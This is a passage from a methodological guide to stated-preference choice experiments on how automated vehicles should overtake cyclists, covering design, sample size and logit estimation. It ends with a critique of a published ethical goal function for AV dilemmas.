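Levels should also resemble what happens on real roads. In *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026), a sensor on a bicycle measured 96 passes at distances from 0.88 to 2.47 metres, with a mean of 1.69 metres. A third were closer than 1.52 metres (5 feet), a common legal minimum. The levels of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres are therefore realistic. However, the researchers recorded 315 overtakings, and the sensor measured only the cars within its range, so the widest passes are probably missing. A distance of 2.0 metres may therefore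 be closer to a typical pass than these measurements suggest.

With two levels of an attribute, researchers can only fit a straight line between them. A third level lets them see whether going from 1.0 to 1.5 metres matters more than going from 1.5 to 2.0. Further levels would show the curve in more detail but require more respondents.

The range is also a compromise. In the original scene the commuter could be five minutes late, and an experiment that stops at 60 seconds offers little guidance on a delay that long. But an extreme level can outweigh all the other attributes. If one option had an oncoming car two seconds away, nearly everyone would pick the other, whatever its delay. *Clinicians' preferences for managing aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage using endothelin receptor antagonists* limited how far two treatments could differ on the complication that doctors cared about most, so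 that other attributes could affect the choice.

Some combinations of levels may be physically impossible. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the first 0.8 metres and the car is 1.8 metres wide, which leaves 0.9 metres between them if the car stays in the lane. A car passing at 1.0 metre would be 0.1 metres over the line, and at 2.0 metres it would be 1.1 metres over. All three passing distances therefore produce a partial crossing, and the experiment could not separate respondents' dislike of crossing the line from their wish to give the cyclist space.

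The designer can get round this by telling respondents that the road varies in width and that each option describes a pass at a different point along it. A car that waits longer may reach a lane wide enough to pass without crossing. But a full crossing at 1.0 or 1.5 metres would require an unrealistically narrow lane unless the cyclist rode well out from the edge, so it is best to exclude those two combinations.

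### Writing the scene

Every respondent reads the same opening scene, which should give the speeds, the weather, the view ahead, the number of cars waiting behind and the meaning of the double line, because people will otherwise make up their own details. Johnston and colleagues warn researchers not to assume that lay people understand or accept information as experts do. Some respondents won't know that a solid double line forbids crossing, and others won't believe that an AV can judge a gap. Follow-up questions can reveal both problems.

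Risk is the hardest part of the scene to describe. If the scene guarantees that every option ends safely, respondents have little reason to care about an oncoming car. If it leaves out the risk, respondents will guess it, and the weight they give to the gap to that car will partly reflect their beliefs about how well AVs drive. Researchers can state the chance of a crash, perhaps with a grid of dots, or ask afterwards how dangerous each option seemed. Stating the chance makes the weights depend less on those beliefs, but only if the figure is defensible and respondents believe it. Asking may be more honest for a manoeuvre with no good crash data.

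The scene also puts the respondent in the role of passenger, cyclist or onlooker with no personal stake. The role should match the purpose of the study. A company studying what customers would choose needs passengers, whereas a regulator deciding what AVs should do has more use for onlookers. *The Social Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems* (Overakker, 2017) used a referendum format, which asks Dutch respondents to answer as citizens. Researchers have to report the role with their results because it can change the answers.

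Researchers could have everyone answer in all three roles, which would allow comparisons within the same person. But this triples the work, and someone who has just answered as a passenger may try to look consistent or fair when answering as a cyclist. *Stakeholder preferences on digital health in Germany* planned to give each person four choice modules, but assigned only one after a pretest showed that four were too many. Random assignment to a single role is the safer choice here too, though it requires a larger sample.

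People have more reason to answer truthfully when they think their answers might influence a real decision. Researchers should therefore tell participants who will receive the results, but they mustn't make up a decision that the results will inform. Reed Mobility (2024) set out to create a process in which developers and regulators consult the public on how self-driving vehicles operate. If a study were part of a process like this, researchers could truthfully tell participants that their answers might influence a decision.

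### Text, video or virtual reality

Text descriptions cost little to produce and give the researcher control. Gros and colleagues chose text because they had to convey six attributes at once. Respondents can compare two columns of text line by line, but they may not know what it feels like to cycle 1.5 metres from a car.

Video conveys that better, but it also shows things the researcher may not have meant to vary, such as engine noise or how smoothly the car steers. People may also misjudge distances on video. Sapienza and Bazilinskyy found that 200 online participants consistently underestimated overtaking distances, particularly the wider ones. If respondents see a 2.0-metre pass as 1.5 metres, the weight estimated for 2.0 metres will reflect their preference for 1.5 metres. A scale drawing labelled with the distance is a sensible compromise for a large survey.

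In virtual reality, respondents can experience traffic at life size. In *Virtual Immersive Reality for Stated Preference Travel Behaviour Experiments* (Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani, 2018), 42 people read about a crossing with AVs, watched an animation of it, and then walked across it wearing a headset. Preferences shifted between formats, but everyone saw the formats in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change. The paper also describes the required programming and traffic-simulation skills as a major hurdle. In *Cyclists' crossing intentions when interacting with automated vehicles*, which had 47 participants, sessions took 60 minutes to cover 16 scenes.

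Samples of that size are too small to compare several groups. Vass, Boeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed the use of technologies such as virtual reality in preference research and note that they are often costly. For the cyclist experiment, virtual reality may be most useful in a small side study that checks whether the written descriptions mislead people.

### Building the choice tasks

Four attributes with three levels each make $3^4 = 81$ profiles, and these make

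$$\frac{81 \times 80}{2} = 3{,}240$$

possible pairs. At 12 pairs per person, it would take 270 respondents to get a single answer to each. Excluding the two impossible combinations of distance and line crossing leaves 63 profiles and 1,953 pairs, which is still far too many. Hewage and colleagues also started with 3,240 pairs and used 16, split into two sets of eight. One pair in the cyclist experiment might look like this:

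| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Passing distance | 1.5 metres | 2.0 metres |
| Line crossing | Partial | None |
| Oncoming car | 9 seconds away | None in sight |

In an *orthogonal design*, the levels of each attribute vary independently of the levels of the others. For four three-level attributes, nine profiles are enough for every passing distance to appear exactly once with every delay, every type of line crossing and every gap. Researchers don't need to guess the results in advance, which makes this design attractive for a first pilot.

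It has two drawbacks here. Full independence requires including the combinations that don't fit on the road, and nine profiles are too few to estimate interactions, in which the effect of one attribute depends on another. An oncoming car should matter much more when the AV crosses the line than when it stays in its lane, so the cyclist experiment needs to measure at least that interaction.

A *D-efficient design* is a set of tasks that a computer selects to make the estimated weights as precise as possible. For tasks with two options, the standard choice model gives the information in the whole set as

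$$I = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta x_s \Delta x_s^{\top}, \qquad \text{D-error} = \det(I^{-1})^{1/K}.$$

Here $\Delta x_s$ lists the differences between the two options in task $s$, $p_s$ is the predicted chance that a respondent picks the first, and $K$ is the number of weights. The program searches for tasks that give a small D-error.

For the same differences between options, a choice task is most informative when people are evenly divided, because the term $p_s(1-p_s)$ is then at its maximum of 0.25. If 95 percent would choose the same car, the term falls to 0.0475 and the answer carries only about a fifth as much information.

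To predict the split, the program needs *prior values*, which are provisional guesses at the weights. Better guesses produce a better design, but the weights are what the experiment is supposed to find out, so researchers usually run a pilot first. *Developing an Australian utility value set*, a study of children's dental health, started with priors of 0.00001 that indicated only whether each change was good or bad, then built a new design from the pilot estimates. *Prioritising health service innovation investments using public preferences* started with priors of zero and afterwards used a Bayesian design, which spreads each prior over a range instead of using one number. Wrong guesses can make a design less efficient than one with no guesses at all, and using a range gives some protection against this.

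A D-efficient design may improve precision only modestly. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomised trial in which patients with schizophrenia answered questions from either an orthogonal or a D-efficient design. Kinter and colleagues, who ran the trial, found no difference between the two sets of estimates in an overall test. Johnston and colleagues also cite evidence that people answer less consistently as designs become more efficient and choices more complex. For the cyclist experiment, the stronger reason to use a D-efficient design is that it can leave out impossible passes and include the interaction.

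The Australian study also gives a minimum number of tasks: $(j-1)s \ge k$, where $j$ is the number of options, $s$ the number of tasks and $k$ the number of weights. Each of the four attributes in the cyclist experiment needs two weights, because the third level is the baseline, and the interaction between line crossing and oncoming traffic adds four more. That makes 12 weights, so 12 pairs would just meet the minimum. A design of 24 pairs, split into two blocks of 12, exceeds the minimum while each respondent still answers only 12.

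Twelve tasks per person is a compromise. According to Johnston and colleagues, a single two-option question gives respondents the clearest incentive to answer truthfully, but researchers would need far more people. Answering several questions lets respondents work out their preferences, though they may also tire or settle on a shortcut, such as always choosing the shorter delay. Showing the tasks in random order keeps these effects from always falling on the same pairs.

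### Whether to offer "neither"

Without an opt-out, someone who dislikes both manoeuvres still has to pick one, and the results can make an unpopular manoeuvre look acceptable. But "neither" is ambiguous in the cyclist scene, because the car has to do something. The respondent might want the car to stay behind the cyclist, want a human to take over, or want to skip a hard question.

A third option, where the car follows the cyclist to the next legal passing place with a stated delay, is clearer. It also reflects the choice that divided the experts. If hardly anyone picks it in the pilot, researchers can reconsider it, as those studying doctors' preferences did after nobody they interviewed wanted the opt-out. If almost everyone picks it, researchers will learn little from the remaining answers about how the car should overtake. Hewage and colleagues handled this problem by asking people who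 chose neither app to choose between the two anyway. They kept these forced answers out of their main analysis because people seemed to decide differently when they had to pick an app.

Many researchers leave the option out. Only two of the about 30 studies reviewed in *Stated preferences in the Iranian health system* (2026) offered it.

### Piloting the survey

Researchers need to test whether people understand the survey before they test the statistics. In a think-aloud interview, a respondent talks through each choice while completing the draft. Someone who says "the car that waits is the one that's been told to be careful" is inferring the AV's character from the delay, and the scene needs rewriting. In *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, pilot participants had to explain key ideas, many of them statistical, in their own words. The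 researchers added a short lesson and a quiz after finding that people misunderstood error rates. Respondents to a driving survey may need similar help with an oncoming car described as "six seconds away".

A larger pilot then supplies the prior values and shows whether any single attribute dominates people's choices. Pilot participants should come from the same population as the main survey. Students are easy to recruit, but they may find a table of options much easier to read than other people do.

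### Who should answer, and how many

The target population is everyone whom the AV's behaviour affects, including people who don't drive, since they ride in robotaxis, cycle and cross roads. Quotas for people without a driving licence and for regular cyclists would ensure the sample contains enough of both. But most online surveys rely on volunteers who have joined a panel, and Johnston and colleagues warn that quotas can't correct for differences nobody measured. For example, volunteers who don't drive may be keener on technology than other non-drivers. Sending invitations by post to randomly chosen addresses is slower but avoids relying on panel volunteers, although some people still won't reply.

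For the number of respondents, many researchers use a rule of thumb from Johnson and Orme, which *Rural women's preferences for cervical cancer screening via HPV self-sampling* sets out. If $n$ is the number of respondents, $t$ the tasks per person, $a$ the options per task and $c$ the largest number of levels in any attribute, then

$$n \ge \frac{500\,c}{t\,a} = \frac{500 \times 3}{12 \times 2} = 62.5.$$

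The cyclist experiment would therefore need about 63 people in each group that researchers want to analyse separately, so that each level appears about 500 times across the survey.

That number is a minimum. The rule does not account for how strong the preferences are, and researchers learn less about the public from 12 answers by one person than from 12 answers by different people. The rule also leaves out interactions, such as the one between line crossing and oncoming traffic. Those two attributes have nine combinations, and the group would need 188 people for each combination to appear 500 times. Analysing drivers and non-drivers separately in each of three roles makes six groups, and including this interaction raises their total from 378 people to 1,128.

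Once a pilot has produced rough weights, a power calculation is better. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a weight $\beta$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need roughly

$$n \ge \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard error that the design would give with a single respondent. If $s$ is 1, a weight of 0.3 takes 88 people and a weight of 0.1 takes 784. A sample of 63 could easily miss a real but modest dislike of crossing the line.

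Quotas alone may leave too few respondents from a small group. If a fifth of the population doesn't drive, a representative sample of 300 contains only 60 non-drivers. Researchers can recruit extra non-drivers and give each non-driver less weight when estimating the views of the whole population.

### Checking the answers

A *dominance test* is a task in which one option is better in every respect that differs. In the cyclist experiment, delay should be the same in both options, because a respondent who thinks the car should be patient might sincerely prefer the longer delay. The options could differ only in passing distance and the gap to oncoming traffic, and a respondent who picks the one with the smaller distance and the smaller gap probably wasn't reading.

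A *repeated task* shows whether people give the same answer twice. The colorectal screening study repeated its fifth task near the end, just before a dominance test. A changed answer can still be sincere. If someone is almost indifferent and would choose car A 60 percent of the time, two independent answers will match only 52 percent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). If they would choose it 90 percent of the time, the answers will match 82 percent of the time. The repeated task should therefore use a pair of cars between which people in the pilot had a clear preference.

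Researchers should decide before the survey whom they will exclude, and report the results with and without those people. They should also publish the full design. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review of 27 choice experiments, found that only 37 percent reported which effects the design could identify, and 52 percent reported how they had randomised the survey. If a study doesn't report which effects its design could identify, a reader can't tell whether an interaction is absent or the design couldn't detect it.

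### Other ways of asking

Choice tasks are demanding, and some questions about AVs don't need them.

| Format | Question in the cyclist case | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | How safe is this pass, from 1 to 5? | Opinion of each manoeuvre | People can rate everything highly |
| Ranking | Put these five passes in order | Order of preference | Even the top choice may be unacceptable |
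| Best-worst scaling | Which of these reasons matters most, and which least? | Relative importance in a long list | Abstract reasons have no units to trade |
| Vignette experiment | How acceptable is this pass? (details vary at random) | Effect of each detail on a judgement | People use the scale differently |

In the thesis *A social driving style of highly automated vehicles from cyclists' perspective*, Dimitroulis had 76 people rate their trust in an AV, its safety and its social behaviour in seven scenes. They gave high scores when the AV moved predictably and let cyclists go first. This finding is useful early in a project, but participants didn't have to give anything up for predictability, so the scores can't show how much delay they would accept in exchange for it.

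Johnston and colleagues advise against using rankings to estimate economic values. Ranking can be harder than picking one option, and the order alone doesn't show whether a person would accept any of the options. They are more open to best-worst scaling with complete profiles, which gets more information from each respondent but requires extra assumptions.

Best-worst scaling of single items would show whether the public puts comfort above efficiency, but not how many seconds of delay people would accept for a wider pass. *Unique and shared partner priorities for supporting engagement in knowledge mobilization* used this method to compare 11 priorities in children's pain research, with 11 tasks of five items each. The same approach would suit the experts' 13 categories of reasons, because 13 tasks of four categories each are enough for every pair to appear together exactly once.

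In a *vignette experiment*, respondents judge one described scene at a time while the researcher varies its details. The researcher can vary the same details as in a choice experiment but ask whether a manoeuvre is acceptable at all. A regulator deciding whether to permit any crossing of a double line may need that answer more than a trade-off rate, because people can prefer one of two overtaking manoeuvres and still want the law to forbid both.

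## Estimating the weights and reading them

After the survey, the researcher knows which car each person picked in each pair, but not how much each attribute contributed to the choice. The researcher then estimates the *utility weights*, which measure how much an attribute level raises or lowers an option's attractiveness. Researchers typically start with the *multinomial logit*, a model that turns the utilities of options into probabilities of choosing them. Gros and colleagues used it in Utrecht to build a formula for AV decisions, and some of their published weights imply views that the participants almost certainly did not hold.

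### From utilities to probabilities

The model assumes that a person attaches a utility to every option $i$ and picks the option with the highest:

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$V_i$ is the part that the researcher can calculate from the description, usually by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up the results. The error $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else that affected the choice, such as a misread number or an imagined detail. The researcher can't observe the error, so the model can only give the probability that option $i$ beats the others:

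$$P(i) = \Pr(\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + V_i - V_j \ \text{ for every other option } j)$$

To calculate this, one has to assume how the errors vary. The multinomial logit assumes that they are independent of each other and all follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which $\Pr(\varepsilon < x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. For any given $\varepsilon_i$, the chance that every other option falls short is a product of such terms. Averaging that product over all values of $\varepsilon_i$, and writing $t$ for $e^{-\varepsilon_i}$, gives

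$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-t\sum_j e^{V_j - V_i}\Big)\,dt = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{V_j - V_i}} = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

Only differences in utility affect the probability of choosing an option. In an example from Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025), a drug with a utility of 2 has a 27 percent chance of being chosen over one with a utility of 3, and the chance is the same if the utilities are 5 and 6. The weight for a single level is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the weight for another level of the same attribute.

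### Weights for the cyclist scene

Suppose a survey about the car behind the cyclist, with no oncoming traffic in sight, produced the weights below. They are invented and serve only to show how to read real ones.

| Attribute | Invented weight |
|---|---|
| Delay | −0.02 per second |
| Passing distance | +1.2 per metre |
| Full line crossing | −0.8, compared with staying in the lane |

A full crossing lowers utility by the same amount as 40 seconds of delay, because $0.8 / 0.02 = 40$. This figure is a *trade-off rate*, the amount of one attribute that people would give up for a unit of another. By the same arithmetic, respondents would accept 60 seconds of delay to give the cyclist another metre.

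Now compare two cars with the same delay. One crosses the line and passes 2.0 metres from the cyclist, while the other stays in its lane and passes at 1.0 metre. The wide pass gains 1.2 for the extra metre and loses 0.8 for the crossing, so

$$P(\text{wide pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4}} = 0.60.$$

Six in ten respondents would choose the wide pass. If it also took 20 seconds longer, the two cars would be level.

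In a real study the calculation runs the other way, from choices to weights. Software searches for the weights that make the observed answers as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood

$$LL = \sum_n \sum_s \ln P_{ns},$$

where $P_{ns}$ is the probability that the model gives to the option person $n$ actually chose in task $s$. If 60 of 100 people chose the wide pass, the task contributes $60\ln P + 40\ln(1-P)$. That sum is highest when $P$ is 0.6, which requires a utility difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4.

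One task can't show how much the distance and the crossing each contribute to the difference of 0.4. The extra metre might be worth 1.2 and the crossing −0.8, or the metre 2.2 and the crossing −1.8. Asking another thousand people the same question would measure the 0.4 more precisely but leave the two weights just as uncertain. Estimating the weights requires tasks that vary distance and crossing separately.

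The weights are also unreliable for delays beyond the survey's 60-second limit, because the survey collected no answers about them. At −0.02 per second, for example, a delay of 300 seconds lowers utility by 6, so the formula predicts that over 99 percent of people would rather cross the line at once than wait that long and then pass at the same distance.

When a task has three or more options, the logit also assumes that the odds between any two of them do not depend on what else is available. This is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose half of respondents want the car to wait and half want it to cross, and the researcher adds a second crossing option that passes one centimetre wider. The model now predicts about a third for each option, so the predicted share for waiting drops from 50 to about 33 percent, although nobody who wanted the car to wait has any reason to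 change their mind. The researcher could therefore make waiting look unpopular by listing more ways to overtake.

### Why weights from two studies are hard to compare

Utility has no natural unit. The errors have a variance of $\pi^2/(6\mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is a scale parameter. Bierlaire shows in *Note on the scale parameter* that the data identify only the product of $\mu$ and each weight. An estimate therefore reflects both how much people care about an attribute and how consistently they answer.

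If a second sample had the same preferences as the first but twice as much random error, perhaps because the text was confusing, all three weights would be half as large, at −0.01, +0.6 and −0.4. Crossing the line would still equal 40 seconds of delay, because the scale cancels out of the ratio, but someone comparing the two studies might wrongly conclude from the smaller weight that the second group minded crossing less. The predicted share for the wide pass would fall from 60 to 55 percent. As the error grows without limit, every option becomes equally likely.

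For this reason, researchers often report ratios, most commonly willingness to pay, which is an attribute's weight divided by the weight for price. The paper on the software package *logitr* (2022) describes a version of the model that estimates willingness to pay directly. But a ratio becomes unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. If some respondents hardly minded delay, their answers might imply that one line crossing is as bad as several hours of waiting, or even a negative amount of time.

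### When people want different things

The basic logit gives everyone the same weights. Real differences in people's weights are called *preference heterogeneity*, and an average can hide them completely. Suppose half of the respondents don't care about the double line, and the other half give crossing it a weight of −1.6. The average is still −0.8, but 77 percent of the first group would choose the wide pass that crosses the line, compared with 40 percent of the second. The trade-off rates are zero for the first group and 80 seconds for the second, so a car programmed with the average of 40 seconds would suit neither.

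A *latent class model* looks for such groups. It estimates separate weights for each class along with the share of people in it, without the researcher having to say in advance who belongs where:

$$P(i) = \sum_c \pi_c\, P(i \mid c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$. The researcher still chooses the number of classes, usually by weighing fit against simplicity, and a class may correspond to no recognisable group of people.

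A *mixed logit* lets the weights vary continuously from person to person. The researcher picks a shape for their distribution, such as a normal curve, and estimates its mean and spread. *MixDPO* (2026), which uses the model to align AI with people's differing preferences, reports that McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, under mild conditions.

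That flexibility makes estimation less dependable. The probability is now an average over the whole distribution, which software approximates with random draws. In *Common mistakes in discrete choice modelling*, Rose fitted the same model to the same answers from 60 people in Sydney and changed only the number of draws. The estimated value of free-flowing travel time, measured against petrol cost, was \$19.03 with 250 draws, \$8.88 with 1,000 and \$13.67 with 100,000. Rose says most papers use between 100 and 1,000. Readers of a mixed logit study should check whether the researchers kept adding draws until the estimates settled.

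### When people refuse to trade

All of these models assume that a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. Someone who would never let the car cross a double line, however long the delay, has no trade-off rate between crossing and delay. If a model is fitted to that person's answers alone, a more negative crossing weight always fits better, so the estimate never settles on a finite value. In a logit that pools all respondents, that person's refusals make the average crossing weight more negative.

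Other people will make such a trade but dislike doing it. Psychologists call a trade-off taboo when it exchanges something sacred, such as a human life, for something secular, such as money. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, added a penalty for this to the usual utility:

$$V = \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \tau I$$

The indicator $I$ equals 1 when an option makes a sacred attribute worse and a secular one better, and $\tau$ is the penalty. There is no penalty for the reverse exchange, paying to save lives.

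In one study, 99 Dutch car commuters chose whether to support or oppose each of 16 transport schemes. Each scheme raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. The estimated penalty was −0.44, nearly as large as the −0.57 for an extra 20 minutes of travel. The evidence for the penalty is weak in the simple logit, where it just misses significance in a two-sided test and leaves the adjusted fit unchanged.

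A mixed logit with the penalty fitted noticeably better than one without. In one version, the penalty is normally distributed with a mean of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53. This puts about a third of commuters above zero, which would mean they enjoy trading lives for money or time. It seems more likely that the normal distribution is the wrong shape. Chorus and colleagues still found a penalty when they used a distribution that rules out positive values.

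*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on larger Dutch samples. In an experiment on health insurance with 708 people, adding penalties to the model cut the estimated willingness to pay for saving 1,000 lives from €1.98 to €0.57 a month. The higher estimate had included people's discomfort with the exchange as well as their concern for the lives. Willingness to pay also varied widely among the three latent classes. It was €0.17 in the class with 17 percent of respondents, €2.98 in the class with 31 percent and €0.43 in the class with 52 percent.

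In a second experiment, on organ transplants, there was no penalty overall. Only one class, with 16 percent of the 691 respondents, showed a penalty, and it was weak. That class was also insensitive to cost, and dividing by its near-zero cost weight gave a willingness to pay of minus €7.07 per 100 lives saved, which the researchers rightly treat as uninformative. The class results also need some caution because the researchers set any significantly positive class penalty to zero, on the ground that it contradicted the theory, so the final models could not show a class that favoured taboo trades.

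In the cyclist scene, trading the cyclist's safety for the passenger's time is the exchange most likely to feel taboo. Suppose one car passes after 10 seconds at 1.5 metres and another after 60 seconds at 2.0 metres, both within the lane. Under the invented weights, 60 percent of people would choose the quick pass. Adding a penalty of −0.5, also invented, for saving time at the cyclist's expense lowers that to 48 percent, so a majority would now choose the slower pass. A penalty is not suitable for modelling people who refuse the exchange altogether. Smeele and colleagues suggest combining the taboo model with classes that follow a strict rule, such as never giving up lives for money.

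### The Utrecht experiment

In December 2025, Gros and colleagues published the most direct attempt so far to turn such weights into AV software. They recruited 89 people through posters and announcements on a university campus. Of these, 78 percent were students, 80 percent were aged 18 to 24, and only 8 percent relied mainly on a car. Two failed the attention and dominance checks, leaving 87.

Each participant answered 24 tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. A task described two actions that an AV could take in an unavoidable dilemma and also offered a third option, in which it took no action. The actions differed in six attributes with four levels each:

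| Attribute | Mildest level | Most serious level |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | No harm | Death |
| Psychological harm | No distress | Severe, lasting trauma |
| Moral responsibility | The victim caused the danger | Someone pushed the victim into it |
| Fair innings | The victim is over 80 | The victim is a child |
| Legality | The AV follows every rule | The AV runs a red light or drives on the wrong side |
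| Environmental harm | Minimal | Major pollution or destruction |

"Fair innings" is the idea that everyone should have the chance to live a full life, so harm to a child counts for more than harm to someone very old.

The researchers call the resulting formula an ethical goal function. It first sorts actions into two groups, one for no harm or minor injury and the other for severe injury or death. Given two possible actions, the AV takes the one in the less harmful group or, if both are in the same group, the one with the higher utility. The weights for each group come from a separate logit model, based on 1,251 answers for minor cases and 837 for serious ones.

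No task mixed the two groups, so the survey did not test the harm-first rule. The researchers kept the groups apart because they expected that people would otherwise look only at physical harm. They based the rule on behaviour in a pilot study, and the only pilot whose size they report had ten participants.

A simplified version of the logits predicted 63.8 percent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also measured agreement between participants using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, as with Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.29, well below the 0.67 usually required even for tentative conclusions. The researchers do not regard this as a failure of the data, because people hold different moral views. They propose latent class and mixed logit models as a next step.

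When asked directly after the tasks, all participants said that an AV should always take physical harm into account. Only 13 percent said the same of legality, and 21 percent thought it should never count. Asked whether the six attributes completely defined AV decision-making, 19 percent said yes, 48 percent maybe and 33 percent no. Many wanted more context, such as the weather or how certain the outcomes were.

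### How good is 63.8 percent?

The low agreement limits how well any model with one set of weights can do. If every task divided participants in the same proportions, with the two actions equally popular overall and nobody choosing the third option, alpha would equal the square of the gap between the two shares. An alpha of 0.29 corresponds to a gap of 0.54, or a split of 77 to 23. Predicting the more popular action in each task would then be right for 77 percent of answers, or a little less if the split varied between tasks. So an accuracy of 63.8 percent is about halfway between guessing and the best a single formula could achieve with these participants. Most of the remaining errors come from disagreement among participants, which better weights could not remove.

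The accuracy figure also gives little evidence of how well the model would predict answers from new people or in new situations. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, fitting the model on four-fifths of the answers and testing it on the rest. Each person gave 24 answers, but each fold held 417 or 418, neither of which is a multiple of 24, so at least some people must have had answers in both the training and the test data. The experiment had only 30 tasks, so the same tasks almost certainly appeared in both as well.

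The reported fit looks more impressive than the accuracy. Gros and colleagues give a $\rho^2$ of 0.43 for serious cases and 0.46 for minor ones, and describe both as strong. The measure is

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{LL}{LL_0},$$

where $LL_0$ is the log-likelihood of a benchmark that ignores the attributes. EPFL's *Adjusted likelihood ratio index*, a note from the technical university in Lausanne, warns that the value has no absolute interpretation. Much depends on the benchmark. Mokhtarian (2016), in *Discrete choice models’ ρ2*, discusses the two usual ones, which treat all options as equally likely or reproduce the share of people who chose each option.

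The published log-likelihoods show that Gros and colleagues used a benchmark in which the three options are equally likely. This benchmark is very easy to beat because participants chose the third option in only 72 of 2,088 answers, or 3.4 percent. The article does not compare the models with a benchmark based on the observed shares, but it reports enough figures to do so. The log-likelihood of that benchmark is the number of answers multiplied by $\sum_j s_j \ln s_j$, where $s_j$ is the share of option $j$. With shares of 3.4, 48.3 and 48.3 percent, the sum is −0.819, compared with $\ln(1/3) = -1.099$ for equal shares.

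| | Serious cases | Minor cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 837 | 1,251 |
| Log-likelihood of the model | −523.9 | −741.5 |
| Benchmark with equal shares | −919.5 | −1,374.4 |
| $\rho^2$ against equal shares | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Benchmark with observed shares | −685.7 | −1,024.9 |
| $\rho^2$ against observed shares | 0.24 | 0.28 |

These recalculated values are approximate. The article reports the 3.4 percent only for all tasks together, so the table assumes the same rate in both groups and an even split between the two actions. The difference is still large. A model based only on how rarely people chose the third option, with no information about harm, age or law, would already score 0.25 against equal shares. More than half of the reported fit comes from the rarity of that choice.

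### A death or a broken rule

In serious cases both actions involve severe injury or death, which the harm-first rule places in the same group. The rule can therefore never tell the AV to prefer an injury to a death. That decision falls to the logit, whose published weights include these:

| Level, serious cases | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severe injury | 0.45 |
| Death | −0.70 |
| Fully legal | 0.00 |
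| Minor infraction | −1.71 |
| Moderate infraction | −1.24 |
| Severe violation | −1.87 |

Consider two actions that are otherwise identical. In one the AV obeys the law and someone dies. In the other it commits a severe violation, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, and someone is severely injured. The article does not work through this comparison, but the sums are short:

$$V_{\text{death, legal}} = -0.70 + 0.00 = -0.70$$

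$$V_{\text{injury, violation}} = 0.45 - 1.87 = -1.42$$

$$P(\text{death, legal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.72}} = 0.67$$

According to the weights, two-thirds of participants would choose the option with the death. An AV that followed the goal function would choose that option every time, because it would always take the action with the higher utility, however small the difference.

The result is similar for a minor infraction, such as the article's example of briefly entering a bus lane to avoid an obstacle. The weights predict that 64 percent would choose a death over a severe injury if doing so avoided the infraction. When the two actions are equally lawful, the predicted share is still 24 percent.

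The participants probably didn't want this, since all of them said physical harm must always count and few said that about legality. People sometimes choose differently from how they say they would, and the researchers noticed such a gap for the victim's age. Some participants may also have thought a severe disability worse than death. But neither possibility explains why a minor infraction counts more heavily than a moderate one, so the weights themselves are probably wrong.

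One problem is that the model had no fixed baseline. The article describes the first level of each attribute as a baseline worth zero, but it reports a standard error of 0.41 for the "fully legal" level, and a value fixed at zero would have none. It also reports 23 parameters for serious cases, which equals the 20 levels in use plus a constant for each of the three options. As Stata's manual explains, only two constants can be estimated with three options, because only differences in utility matter. For the same reason, the model can't estimate a separate weight for every level of an attribute here.

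This does not affect the predicted probabilities, but it makes individual weights and their significance tests misleading. The article calls severe injury "positively weighted", which wrongly suggests that participants liked it. Only the gap of 1.15 between the weights for severe injury and death is meaningful, because adding 5 to both weights and to the constant for the third option would not change any prediction.

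A more serious problem is the small number of tasks. Only 12 of the 30 concerned serious cases. With proper baselines, there are 15 unknowns to estimate, of which 14 are differences between levels of the six attributes and one is any tendency to pick whichever action came first. However many people respond, 12 tasks produce only 12 splits between the two actions, which alone cannot determine 15 unknowns, just as a single task about the cyclist could not separate how much people value a metre from how much they mind crossing the line. Any further information has to come from people who chose the third option, and at the overall rate of 3.4 percent there would have been about 29 such answers.

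In these conditions, the software can raise one weight and lower another with hardly any loss of fit. Statisticians call this collinearity, and Gros and colleagues reported it in their results, with correlations above 0.8 in absolute value for 13 pairs of parameters in the serious model and 30 in the minor one. If legality and physical harm tended to change together across the 12 tasks, the estimated weight for legality may include some of the influence of death. Checking this would require the list of tasks.

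The article mostly treats the correlations instead as evidence of how participants think. For example, it takes the correlation of 0.93 between the weights for moderate and severe violations as a sign that people group legal breaches together. But a correlation between two estimates mainly shows that the data could not be used to estimate them separately. If the tasks rarely separated the two levels, the correlation would be high whatever participants thought about the law.

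To deal with the problem, the researchers dropped or merged parameters until about 14 remained in each model. They report that all the remaining weights had the expected signs. The 63.8 percent accuracy is for these smaller models, but the weights they published in full are from the larger ones. A developer who copied the published weights into a car would be using numbers whose accuracy the cross-validation never measured, including the preference for a lawful death.

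The data are in a public repository, so others can refit the model with fixed baselines and fewer levels. If death still counted for less than a minor infraction, the result would be worth taking seriously. Anyone who wants to use the function now could simply put death in its own harm group, which would make the AV choose an injury over a death without using the logit. That change would be based on the designer's judgement rather than the survey.

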